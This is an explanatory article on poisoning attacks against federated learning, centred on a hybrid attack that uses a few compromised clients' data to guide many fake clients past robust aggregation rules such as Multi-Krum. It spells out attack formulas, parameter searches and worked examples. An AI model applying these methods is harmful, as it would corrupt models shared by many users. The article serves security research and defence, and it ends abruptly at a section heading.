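# Why robust aggregation can fail in federated learning when an attacker combines compromised and injected clients

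## Federated learning and what robust aggregation promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or in many separate organisations. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them into a model that all the clients share. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, as Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues report in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025).

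Federated learning keeps the clients' data private, but this also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send anything. Researchers have designed robust aggregation rules, which combine the clients' contributions in ways that limit the damage a malicious minority can do. These rules stop many crude attacks, but they can fail against a hybrid attacker, who takes over a few real clients, learns from their data what ordinary contributions look like, and adds many fake clients whose harmful contributions look much the same.

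### One training round

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks n of its N clients and sends them the current model, which is a long vector of numbers (the parameters). Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes and sends back its update, which is the trained parameters minus the parameters it received. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the n updates into a single vector, scales that vector by a learning rate and adds it to the model.

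The number of clients varies widely. Khan and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" systems, which have from a few thousand to billions of clients with a tiny fraction active in each round, from "cross-silo" systems, in which up to about a hundred organisations all take part in every round. *Fake or Compromised?*, by Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, divides CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 1,000 simulated clients. The server picks 25 clients at random in each round, each makes five passes over its own images, and training lasts 2,000 rounds.

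The standard aggregation rule is the plain average, which a single client can corrupt. For example, suppose five clients are training a model with one parameter. Four are honest, meaning they follow the protocol on real data, and send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The fifth sends −104. The average of all five is now −20, so the model moves twenty times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. To force the average to any value v, the attacker sends 5v minus the sum of the other updates. An attacker who cannot see the other updates will miss the exact value, but can still corrupt the average by sending a large enough number. A model with a million parameters is just as vulnerable, because the same arithmetic applies to each parameter.

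The median of those five numbers is 1.0, the same as it would be without the attacker. Robust rules are attractive because they can limit an attacker's influence in this way. The best known are Krum and its extension Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, norm bounding and centered clipping.

### Kinds of poisoning, kinds of malicious client

Poisoning attacks corrupt the model during training. Untargeted poisoning, the kind discussed here, lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, so it shows up in test accuracy. Targeted poisoning lowers accuracy only on particular inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. A backdoored model can therefore still score well on ordinary tests.

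A second distinction concerns what the attacker touches. In data poisoning the attacker changes only the training data on a malicious client, for instance by swapping the labels on its images, and the client's software then computes an update from the false data in the normal way. In model poisoning the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning is the stronger of the two, because the attacker can send any vector at all, including one that no dataset would produce. (A survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, also covers attacks that extract private information from the training process, which are a separate problem.)

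The attacker also needs clients and can get them in two ways. A compromised client is a real one that the attacker has taken over, perhaps with malware or phishing. An injected client, also called a fake or Sybil client, is one that the attacker has created and added to the system. Mozaffari and colleagues observe that research on poisoning divides into papers that assume the attacker compromises less than 1% of the real clients and papers that assume the attacker injects enough fake clients to make up more than 10% of the total.

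A compromised client gives the attacker real data and an identity that the system already accepts. With real data, the attacker can run the honest training procedure and see what an honest update looks like. Compromising many clients is difficult, though, because each device has its own owner and defences. Injected clients are easier to create in large numbers, since one machine can emulate many Android phones and the attacker fully controls each one. An injected client receives the current model like any other client, but it has no genuine data, so the attacker can't use it to work out how honest clients will change the model.

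Compromised and injected clients both count as malicious, and the malicious rate is their share of all clients after injection. An attacker who adds 250 fake clients to 1,000 honest ones reaches a malicious rate of 20% (250 of 1,250).

### The guarantee

Robust rules do not promise to recover the honest average. They promise an output within some distance of it, and that distance grows with the spread of the honest updates. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave this promise a form that much later work has adopted. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S containing n − f of them,

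‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², with the sum running over the members i of S.

The number of updates in the round is n, and f is the number of malicious updates the rule must withstand, which must be less than n/2. The vectors xᵢ are the updates, S is the set of honest clients, |S| = n − f is their number, and x̄ is the average of their updates. Double bars denote the length of a vector, so the left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. The right side, leaving out κ, is the variance of the honest updates, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The robustness coefficient κ (kappa) is the maximum squared error allowed per unit of honest variance. The malicious vectors can take any value. Because the server cannot identify the honest clients, the inequality must hold for every possible S.

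Suppose the honest four of the five clients instead send −3, 0, 2 and 5. Their average is still 1.0, but if the attacker again sends −104, the median of the five is 0 and the model does not move. The median still meets its guarantee. Its squared error is 1, and the variance of the honest updates is 8.5, compared with 0.005 in the first example. The honest clients disagreed enough that the permitted error is large enough to cancel a whole round's progress.

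Allouah and colleagues showed in the same paper that κ can never be smaller than f/(n − 2f). An example with ten clients, two of them malicious, shows why. Suppose eight updates equal 0 and two equal 1. If the attacker sent the two 1s, the honest updates are all 0 and their variance is zero, so the inequality forces the output to be exactly 0. But the two 1s could instead come from honest clients with unusual data, while the attacker sent two of the 0s. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is one third of the variance. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can tell them apart, and κ must be at least 1/3, which matches the formula's 2/(10 − 4).

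The table lists this floor for several malicious shares. The last column gives the corresponding distance from the honest average, in units of the typical honest deviation (the square root of the variance).

| Malicious share of the round's updates | Smallest possible κ | Error that even an ideal rule must allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.35 deviations |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 deviations |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 deviations |
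| 40% | 2 | 1.4 deviations |
| 49% | 24.5 | 4.9 deviations |

Actual aggregation rules have weaker guarantees. At a 20% share, the formulas that Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collect in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* give a κ of about 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 8 for Krum. These are proven upper bounds, and the true values may be lower. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) therefore define κ* as the smallest constant for which a given rule's guarantee holds, and show that several constants earlier work considered tight are loose. Their paper also gives the first proven guarantee for Multi-Krum, which practitioners tend to prefer to Krum. At a 20% share, their bounds place its κ* between roughly 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages n − f updates. Even the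 lower value allows an error larger than the typical honest deviation.

The bottom row of the table refers to a different quantity, the breakdown point, which is the share of malicious inputs beyond which an attacker can push a rule's output arbitrarily far. For the plain average it is effectively zero, since one client is enough. No rule can have a breakdown point above one half, because at that point the attacker's group is as large as the honest one and could pass for it. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* that the only way around this limit is for the server to have its own clean data or prior statistical knowledge. The breakdown point doesn't measure how large the error is below that share, so a rule with the best possible breakdown point may still do badly when 20% of inputs are malicious.

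### Why differing data leave an error behind

Honest clients' updates differ because each client trains on small random batches, which adds noise, and because clients hold different kinds of data. Larger batches reduce the noise, as does momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Neither method removes differences in the data, such as those between people's handwriting. Data that differ in this way are called heterogeneous, or non-IID, and these differences limit how well any aggregation rule can work.

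Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when one client's update looks "weird", the server cannot tell whether it is an attack that should be dropped or the work of an honest client with rare and valuable data. They formalize this by proving that for any training algorithm there is a case in which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order δζ², where δ is the malicious share and ζ² bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients. A perfectly trained model would have a gradient of zero. More rounds or more computing power do not help, because they do not reveal which clients were honest.

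The bound ζ² is a crude description of real data, since disagreement between clients often grows as the model moves away from a good solution. In fact no fixed bound exists even for ordinary least-squares regression. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use two constants instead and let the honest variance be as large as G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the average honest gradient. G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and B how fast disagreement grows away from it. With these constants the breakdown point of the whole training process falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). Below that point, every algorithm must in the worst case leave an error proportional to

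G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The proof works like the example with ten clients. Either of two different sets of clients could be the honest one, and their best models lie some distance apart, so any single answer is wrong for at least one set.

The lower breakdown point also appears in practice. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their updates. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, in each case first averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed to converge once the malicious share passed one quarter, the value the formula gives for B² = 2.

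Work from 2026 makes these limits more precise but does not remove them. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that for the usual training method an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable in the worst case, so a rule with a large κ can cause more error than the malicious share alone would suggest. Their proof uses a rule that errs in the same direction every round, by the amount the guarantee permits, and these errors together push the model steadily off course. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, show that in regression problems B² shrinks as clients use more fresh data per round, so enough data removes the requirement that κB² stay below 1. The remaining error is κ times the real differences between clients, which more data per client does not reduce. *Optimal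 Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound for systems that must also protect each client's privacy, and heterogeneity is again the obstacle.

The one exception is when a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. G is then zero, the honest gradients all vanish at that model, and an attacker stands out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum, provided B² is small enough given the share of malicious clients, and they argue that large neural networks can usually fit the data this well. But when Ruan and colleagues tested 17 clients holding very different handwritten digits, robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging even with no attacker present. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes the limit of training, but operators can only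 train for a finite time.

### What outlier filtering takes for granted

Robust aggregation assumes that few clients are malicious, and several rules also require the number of malicious clients as an input. Mozaffari and colleagues give Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to guess. That number varies between rounds. If 20% of clients are malicious, a random draw of 25 contains five malicious clients on average, but about one round in nine contains eight or more. The assumption that malicious clients are few is reasonable when the attacker has to break into every device separately, but much less so when clients are easy to create.

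Filtering also relies on honest updates resembling one another. If about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, the true average is close to 0, but Krum and both kinds of median return +1 or −1 because they pick a value that some clients hold. Karimireddy and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits with 20 clients, no attacker, and some digits much rarer than others. When the data was spread evenly over the clients, the robust rules came within about one percentage point of plain averaging. When different clients held different digits, plain averaging still reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

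Finally, robust aggregation depends on harmful updates looking unusual. Norm bounding, for example, works only if an update must be large to do damage. Karimireddy and his co-authors tested the general assumption with an attack called mimic, in which five malicious clients out of 25 copy the update of one honest client. The server then receives only updates that honest clients produced, so there is nothing to filter out. On heterogeneous data, Krum's accuracy dropped to 37.3% and the coordinate-wise median's to 64.3%, while the undefended average stayed at 92.7%. The attacker must know an honest client's update, however, which a fake client with no data cannot work out for itself.

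## How a hybrid attack uses a few real clients to inform many fake ones

Injected clients are easy to create but have no real data, and compromised clients have real data but are hard to get in large numbers. In *Fake or Compromised?*, published in 2024 at the computer security conference ESORICS, Mozaffari and colleagues combined the two. Their hybrid attacker compromises between 0.1% and 0.5% of the real clients and injects a much larger number of fake ones, whose harmful updates all start from an estimate of what honest clients will send. (The word has a second meaning in this literature: Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, call an attack hybrid when it mixes aggressive changes to a few sensitive parameters with subtle changes that build up over many rounds.)

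An attacker with a few compromised clients can add injected ones to take part in more rounds. Suppose the attacker has compromised five clients out of 1,000, and the server picks 25 at random in each round. At least one of the five takes part in only about one round in eight, and the attacker can send nothing in the others. With 106 injected clients added, at least one malicious client takes part in about 93% of rounds, and an average round includes two or three. The server also sends the current model to the injected clients it picks, and the attacker needs that model to work out what honest clients are about to send.

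### From stolen data to a benign reference

The attacker prepares once, before sending anything harmful. It first copies the training data from the compromised clients and trains an image generator on them, one class of image at a time. Mozaffari and colleagues mainly used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from real images and can then make new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker generates five images of each class for every injected client. With ten classes, that is 50 images per injected client, the same number an average honest client holds in the CIFAR10 experiments (50,000 training photographs over 1,000 clients). The attacker then divides the synthetic images unevenly, as data is divided among real clients, so that one injected client might hold mostly ships and another mostly dogs.

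In every round, the attacker takes the current model, chooses 25 injected clients at random, and trains the model separately on each one's synthetic images, as an honest client would. This produces 25 updates that stand in for the honest updates, which the attacker never sees. The average of these 25 updates is the benign reference, the attacker's estimate of the average honest update. The attacker shifts this reference in a harmful direction, as far as the server's aggregation rule allows, and every malicious client the server picked that round sends the result. The synthetic images and stand-in updates never reach the server. The attacker uses them only to work out what the malicious clients should send, so this is a model poisoning attack even though much of the work goes into preparing data.

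The generator can learn only from the data on the compromised clients, which may be very little. In the CIFAR10 experiments, an attacker with one compromised client had no photographs of cats, frogs or trucks, and only one of an airplane. The diffusion model memorised that photograph and produced noisy versions of it. With three compromised clients, the attacker had six airplane photographs but still none of trucks. With five, it had ten airplane photographs, and the generated airplanes were visibly better. The benign reference is therefore a rough estimate, but it can still be enough for an effective attack. At a malicious rate of 10%, the attacker with one compromised client reduced the accuracy of a model protected by Multi-Krum by 35 percentage points.

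Mozaffari and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find public data resembling the clients' data can train on that instead of stolen data, and then needs no compromised clients. They add that such public data are often unavailable for proprietary applications.

The attacker must also know which aggregation rule the server uses, because the harmful update is fitted to it. Keeping the rule secret may not help the server much, though. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), which introduced the method for fitting the update, also gives a version for attackers who do not know the rule. This version keeps the harmful update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In one of the paper's CIFAR10 comparisons, in which the attacker could not see the honest clients' updates, this kind of attack lowered accuracy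 by 44.5 points, and the kind fitted to a known rule lowered it by 45.6.

### The blind formula and the informed formula

Mozaffari and colleagues compare the hybrid attack with one by Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, which was the first poisoning attack to rely on fake clients alone. The attacker begins by choosing a "base model", which has the same structure as the shared model but random parameters, so its answers are no better than guesses. In every round t, each injected client that the server picks sends the update

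λ(w′ − wₜ).

Here w′ stands for the parameters of the base model and wₜ for those of the current shared model. Their difference is the step that would turn the shared model into the useless base model. The number λ (lambda) scales this step up so that it still has an effect after the server combines it with the honest updates. The attacker needs only the current model and does not have to know the aggregation rule or the server's learning rate.

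Aiming at the same base model throughout training is important. Cao and Gong tried two simpler blind attacks, one that sends random noise and one that reverses the model's most recent change. They tested these and MPAF on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, with 100 fake clients beside 1,000 real ones and the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. The simpler attacks lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while MPAF lowered it by 32. Cao and Gong suspect the simpler attacks push the model in different directions in different rounds, so the pushes partly cancel, whereas MPAF always pulls towards the same point. The size of λ mattered much less. They set it to one million by default, but any value of 1 or more worked about as well in their tests.

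For the hybrid attack, Mozaffari and colleagues use the method of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, known as DYN-OPT. Every malicious client sends

b + γp.

The vector b is the benign reference, p is a harmful direction, and γ (gamma) sets how far the update moves from b along p. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three choices of p. The first points in the opposite direction to b. The second also opposes b but changes every parameter by the same amount. The third lowers each parameter in proportion to how much the honest updates vary there, on the reasoning that a large change is less noticeable where honest updates already differ. The most damaging choice depends on the dataset, so the attacker selects p to suit it.

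To find γ, the attacker runs a private copy of the server's rule on the stand-in updates and some trial malicious ones. The attacker starts with a large γ, reduces it until the trial updates succeed, and then searches for the largest value that still works. What counts as success depends on the rule. Multi-Krum averages a selected subset of the updates, so the attacker looks for the largest γ at which it still selects all the malicious ones. The median and the trimmed mean work on each parameter separately and never reject a whole update, so the attacker looks for the γ that moves the rule's output furthest from b. Norm bounding only limits an update's length, so the attacker just shrinks the harmful update to the permitted length. The malicious updates are all identical, which helps especially against Krum and Multi-Krum because those rules favour updates with close neighbours.

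A model with one parameter, currently equal to 2, shows the difference between the two formulas. Its aggregation rule, invented for this example, discards any update more than 2.3 from the median and averages the rest. Eight honest clients send updates very close to 1.0, and two clients are malicious. A blind attacker with a base model at −3 and a λ of 10 sends 10 × (−3 − 2) = −50 from both malicious clients. The rule discards these updates, and the model moves by 1.0, as it should.

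An informed attacker has a benign reference of 1.0 and uses −1 as the harmful direction. When it searches for γ, 8 and 4 fail, 2 succeeds, 3 fails, and the search converges on 2.3. Both malicious clients then send 1.0 − 2.3 = −1.3, which the rule keeps, and the model moves by (8 × 1.0 − 2 × 1.3)/10 = 0.54. Each informed update is almost forty times smaller than the blind one, but together they cancel nearly half of the round's progress.

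DYN-OPT improves on two earlier attacks described in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). LIE ("Little Is Enough") adds a small amount of noise to the average honest update. STAT-OPT pushes against that average in a fixed direction, using a γ that gets past the rule but is not the largest that would. DYN-OPT adapts the direction to the data and searches for the largest γ that still gets past the rule.

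All three methods need honest updates as a starting point, and attackers in earlier experiments had plenty of data for computing them. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DYN-OPT on CIFAR10, they normally gave the attacker 10 of the 50 clients, each with 1,000 photographs. Even an attacker who could not see the other clients' updates therefore had 10,000 real photographs from which to compute a reference. A hybrid attacker with five compromised clients of average size has about 250 photographs.

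### The experiments and the malicious rate

Mozaffari and colleagues tested their attack on two image datasets, CIFAR10 and FEMNIST. They divided CIFAR10's photographs among the 1,000 simulated clients by drawing class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client an uneven mix of classes. FEMNIST contains 671,585 images of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of its 3,400 clients holds one person's handwriting, so the data are heterogeneous without any artificial division. Training on FEMNIST lasted 1,000 rounds, half as many as on CIFAR10, and the server again picked 25 clients per round. The researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds and report the median result.

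The experiments tested malicious rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, with five attackers at each rate. One injects fake clients and uses MPAF. Three are hybrid attackers that compromise 0.1%, 0.3% or 0.5% of the real clients, which means 1, 3 or 5 clients on CIFAR10 and 4, 11 or 17 on FEMNIST. The last attacker uses only compromised real clients, to show how DYN-OPT performs with plenty of real data.

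The study measures damage as attack impact, which is the best test accuracy the model reaches at any point in training without an attack, minus the best it reaches under attack. This measure favours the defender, because a model that climbs to 60% accuracy by round 400 and then collapses to 10% is recorded at 60%. A server could benefit from that earlier peak only if it had kept a copy of the best model and had clean test data to identify it. An operator who deploys the model from the last round could lose more accuracy than the attack impact suggests, and is unlikely to lose less.

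Attack impact is also limited by how accurate the model is without an attack. On CIFAR10, the median reaches 76.05% without an attack, so it can lose only about 66 points before it falls to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten equally common classes. The trimmed mean reaches 83.66% and can lose almost 74. The same impact can therefore leave two models with different accuracies.

Injecting clients enlarges the total, so reaching a 10% malicious rate among 1,000 clients takes more than 100 fake ones. Let N be the number of real clients before the attack, c the number of these that the attacker compromises, f the number of fake clients injected, and r the malicious rate. The attacker controls c + f clients out of N + f, so

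r = (c + f)/(N + f).

Multiplying out gives rN + rf = c + f, and collecting the terms in f gives

f = (rN − c)/(1 − r).

With 1,000 real clients (N = 1,000), a malicious share of 10% (r = 10%) and one compromised client (c = 1), the attacker needs 99/0.9 = 110 injected clients. With five compromised clients, the attacker needs 95/0.9 = 105.6, which rounds up to 106. The study's tables use these numbers, although one passage in the preprint gives 111 for the first case. At a malicious share of 30%, an attacker with one compromised client needs 428 injected ones.

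The formula also shows that each additional compromised client saves the attacker only 1/(1 − r) injected clients, or about 1.1 when the rate r is 10%. Since injecting a fake client is usually far easier than compromising a real one, the only good reason to compromise a client is to use its data.

Percentages of malicious clients from different papers are not always comparable. Cao and Gong divide the number of fake clients by the number of genuine ones, so their 10% means 100 fake clients alongside 1,000 genuine ones, or 9.1% of all clients. The gap widens as the proportion of fake clients grows, and their 25% is 20% of all clients.

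### Why copies of the stolen data are not enough

Instead of using a generator, the attacker could simply give the injected clients copies of the stolen photographs. Mozaffari and colleagues compare these approaches on CIFAR10 in their preprint, though the conference paper leaves the comparison out. The attacker has five compromised and 106 injected clients against 995 honest ones, a malicious rate of 10%. The injected clients hold copied photographs in one version, synthetic images from the diffusion model in another, and synthetic images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) in the third. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

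The table gives the attack impact in percentage points for each of the four aggregation rules. For norm bounding, the server limits every update to a length of 0.5.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Impact with copied photographs | Impact with a GAN | Impact with a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.05% | 10.96 | 41.33 | 42.57 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.66% | 9.62 | 54.72 | 55.77 |
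| Multi-Krum | 83.44% | 6.52 | 43.51 | 47.79 |
| Norm bounding | 78.86% | 5.07 | 29.45 | 34.07 |

(The 5.07 is probably a slip, since the accuracies reported for that case differ by 5.25 points.)

Synthetic images made the attack about four to seven times as damaging as copies did. With the diffusion model, the impact under Multi-Krum was within two points of the 49.29 achieved by an attacker with 100 compromised clients. The choice of generator mattered much less. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the results for the GAN and the diffusion model differed by little more than the variation between runs. The diffusion model led more clearly under Multi-Krum and norm bounding, by four to five points.

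Under three of the four rules, the informed attack with copied photographs did less damage than the blind attack, which uses no data, at the same malicious rate. Under the trimmed mean, the blind attack caused a loss of 39.78 points, compared with 9.62 for the informed attack with copies. The median and norm bounding show the same pattern, and the copies did more damage only under Multi-Krum. Having real data is evidently not enough on its own to make the hybrid attack strong.

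Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of variety among the reference updates. Clients that train on copies of the same photographs produce nearly the same update, leaving the attacker little room to search for a harmful one. This explanation fits how DYN-OPT finds γ, because the attacker must estimate from the reference updates how much honest updates differ. If the reference updates are almost identical, even a slightly shifted update looks like an outlier when the attacker simulates Multi-Krum, and the search settles on a γ much smaller than the real server would have accepted. When the attacker simulates the median or the trimmed mean, tightly clustered reference updates keep the output nearly the same for almost any γ, so the attacker learns little about which value to choose.

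A generator trained only on the same few hundred photographs gives the attacker no information about the other 995 clients' data, but it can still help by producing varied images. When the attacker divides these images unevenly among the injected clients, the stand-in updates spread out more like real ones.

The paper's second explanation, that the server can detect uniform updates more easily, is less convincing. DYN-OPT makes all the malicious updates in a round identical whichever images the attacker starts from, so every version of the attack is equally uniform. The main explanation does not fit norm bounding very well either. Against that defense, the attacker only has to shrink the update to the permitted length and does not need to estimate how much deviation will pass, yet copies still produced a far weaker attack than synthetic images did. Perhaps the copies also led to a poor choice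 of direction. The experiment cannot settle this, because changing the images changes the average of the stand-in updates, their spread and possibly the harmful direction all at once.

Later attacks have used parts of the same design. In *PCDM* (2026), compromised clients use a generative model to produce poisoned training data, without any injected clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the injected clients and has malicious clients with real data make doctored images for them. This is data poisoning, because the injected clients train normally on the doctored images. The attack is targeted and aims to make the model mistake one class for another, such as a handwritten 1 for a 7. By default, 20 of the 50 original clients are malicious and each creates five fake ones, so 120 of the 150 clients (80%) are malicious. The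 attack does not test robust aggregation, because the server uses a weighted average and no aggregation rule can be expected to withstand a malicious majority of that size.

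## Multi-Krum rejects blind fakes but accepts informed ones

The hybrid attack's advantage over the blind attack is larger against Multi-Krum than against the median or the trimmed mean. With 10% of clients malicious, the blind attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR10 model protected by Multi-Krum by only 1.3 percentage points, while a hybrid attack with one compromised client lowered it by 35 points. In both attacks, all the malicious clients in a round send the same update, but the attacks differ in how far that update lies from the honest ones.

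### Scoring an update by its neighbours

Multi-Krum repeats a simpler rule, Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). ("Byzantine" participants are those that may behave arbitrarily.) They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. A single attacker cannot exploit this rule, but it fails when two work together. The first sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far away, and the second sends that average, which always has the smallest total. They also considered searching for the most compact group of the right size. This is harder to exploit but soon becomes impractical, because there are 53,130 possible groups of 20 among 25 updates and more than 10²⁰ groups of 80 among 100.

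Krum is a compromise between these ideas. Let n be the number of updates in the round and m the number of malicious ones. The score of update xᵢ is

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², with the sum running over the n − m − 2 updates closest to xᵢ.

The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Very distant updates no longer affect the choice, because they are not near neighbours of any other update.

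The rule requires n to be greater than 2m + 2. At most m − 1 of a malicious update's n − m − 2 neighbours can also be malicious, so its score includes at least n − 2m − 1 distances to honest updates. The condition keeps that number at two or more, so malicious updates cannot get a low score just by resembling one another.

Blanchard and his co-authors proved that if Krum picks a malicious update, the distances between honest updates limit how far that update can be from the true gradient. The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source and that their updates vary little. With 25 updates, five of them malicious, the formula requires the typical honest deviation to be less than about 9% of the gradient's length. Clients with different data are unlikely to agree that closely. Even clients with similar data stop meeting the condition late in training, because the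 gradient shrinks but the noise in their updates does not. Blanchard and his co-authors note that attackers can then exploit this noise.

Krum uses only one client's update, which wastes the other clients' work. Multi-Krum picks an update with Krum, sets it aside, repeats the process on the remaining updates, and averages the ones it picked. It can pick c updates as long as n − c is greater than 2m + 2. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the lowest-scoring updates. The 2026 guarantee from Bareilles and colleagues covers the faster version, whereas Mozaffari and colleagues describe the repeated one.

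### An example with seven updates

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server receives seven updates, two of them malicious. Krum can run because seven is greater than 2 × 2 + 2. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the three nearest other updates. The five honest clients hold different data and send (2, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (3, 2) and (3, −2), which average (2, 0). The table shows three things the attacker might try.

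| The two malicious updates | Lowest malicious score | Lowest honest score | Update that Krum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at (−50, 0) | 5,210 | 15 | (2, 0), honest |
| One at (−0.5, 0), one at (−50, 0) | 18.75 | 15 | (2, 0), honest |
| Both at (−0.5, 0) | 12.5 | 15 | (−0.5, 0), malicious |

The first row corresponds to a blind attacker. Each malicious update has an identical copy at distance zero, but its other two neighbours are honest and more than 50 units away. In the last row, the malicious updates are close to the honest ones. Each has one neighbour at a squared distance of 0 and two at 6.25, for a score of 12.5, which is lower than the best honest score of 15 (5 + 5 + 5) and therefore wins. The update that then moves the model backwards hardly looks unusual, since it lies 2.5 from the honest average and four of the five honest updates lie 2.24 from that average.

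The second row shows why coordination helps. The update at (−0.5, 0) is the same as in the last row, but without an identical copy nearby, its score includes the distance to a third honest neighbour, and Krum rejects it. In a group of m identical updates, each has m − 1 neighbours at distance zero. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors, the attacker uses the same trick, replacing all the malicious updates with their mean and then moving that mean towards the honest mean until Krum selects it. The attack also succeeded against Krum with a single malicious client, so an attacker who comes close enough to the honest updates does not need accomplices.

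Krum puts honest clients at a disadvantage when their data are heterogeneous. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) explains that Krum takes the tightest cluster of updates to be the honest one. But clients with different data send updates that lie apart, while an attacker can make its updates identical. The paper also describes FoolsGold, a defence that instead treats very similar updates as a sign of collusion and gives them less weight.

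Researchers had used fake clients against Krum before the hybrid attack. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020), colluding fake clients add noise to their updates and adjust it until the fake updates are as far from honest updates as honest updates are from each other.

### Why small shifts are enough in large models

Real models have far more than two parameters, which helps the attacker. Squared distances add up over parameters, so two updates that differ by a small amount s in each of d parameters are s√d apart. With a million parameters and a typical difference of 0.001, that distance is 1. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that an attacker can therefore copy the honest average in every parameter but one, change that one by 1, a thousand times the typical difference,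 and still be no further from the average than an honest update is. The attacker needs only an estimate of the honest average, which the hybrid attacker's benign reference provides.

The attacker can also spread the change across all parameters. Shifting each one by 0.001 in a harmful direction again gives a distance of 1, but no single parameter looks odd. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg used this approach in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). They point out that in a large model even the best honest update has some parameters far from the mean, so a malicious update that is slightly off everywhere can score better than any honest one. Against Krum, the attacker can estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates from a few corrupted clients, and only one of them has to send the malicious update.

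An honest deviation of the same size does much less harm because honest clients deviate in different directions, and their deviations largely cancel when the server averages them. If the directions are unrelated, averaging 16 honest updates reduces the typical deviation to a quarter of its size. Malicious clients all deviate in the same direction, so averaging their updates does not reduce the deviation.

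A simplified calculation shows how large the malicious shift can be. Suppose every honest update lies a distance D from the honest average, in a direction unrelated to the others. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2D². If a malicious update lies a distance δ from the same average, also in an unrelated direction, its squared distance to each honest update is about D² + δ².

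With 25 updates, five of them malicious, each score is the sum of 18 squared distances. If δ is at least D, an honest update's 18 nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is 18 × 2D² = 36D². A malicious update with four identical companions scores 14(D² + δ²), which is lower if δ is less than about 1.25D. Krum would therefore rank a malicious update ahead of the honest ones even if it were up to about 25% further from the honest average than they are. Without companions, a malicious update would score lower only if δ were less than D.

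Multi-Krum is somewhat stricter. Each time it selects and removes one of the five identical updates, the others have one fewer identical neighbor, and for the last one the limit on the shift is back at D. All five can still be accepted with a shift about as large as an ordinary honest deviation. On heterogeneous data, or late in training, that deviation can be longer than the honest average itself, and the shift is then large enough to point the update in the wrong direction.

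### Filtering can raise the attacker's weight

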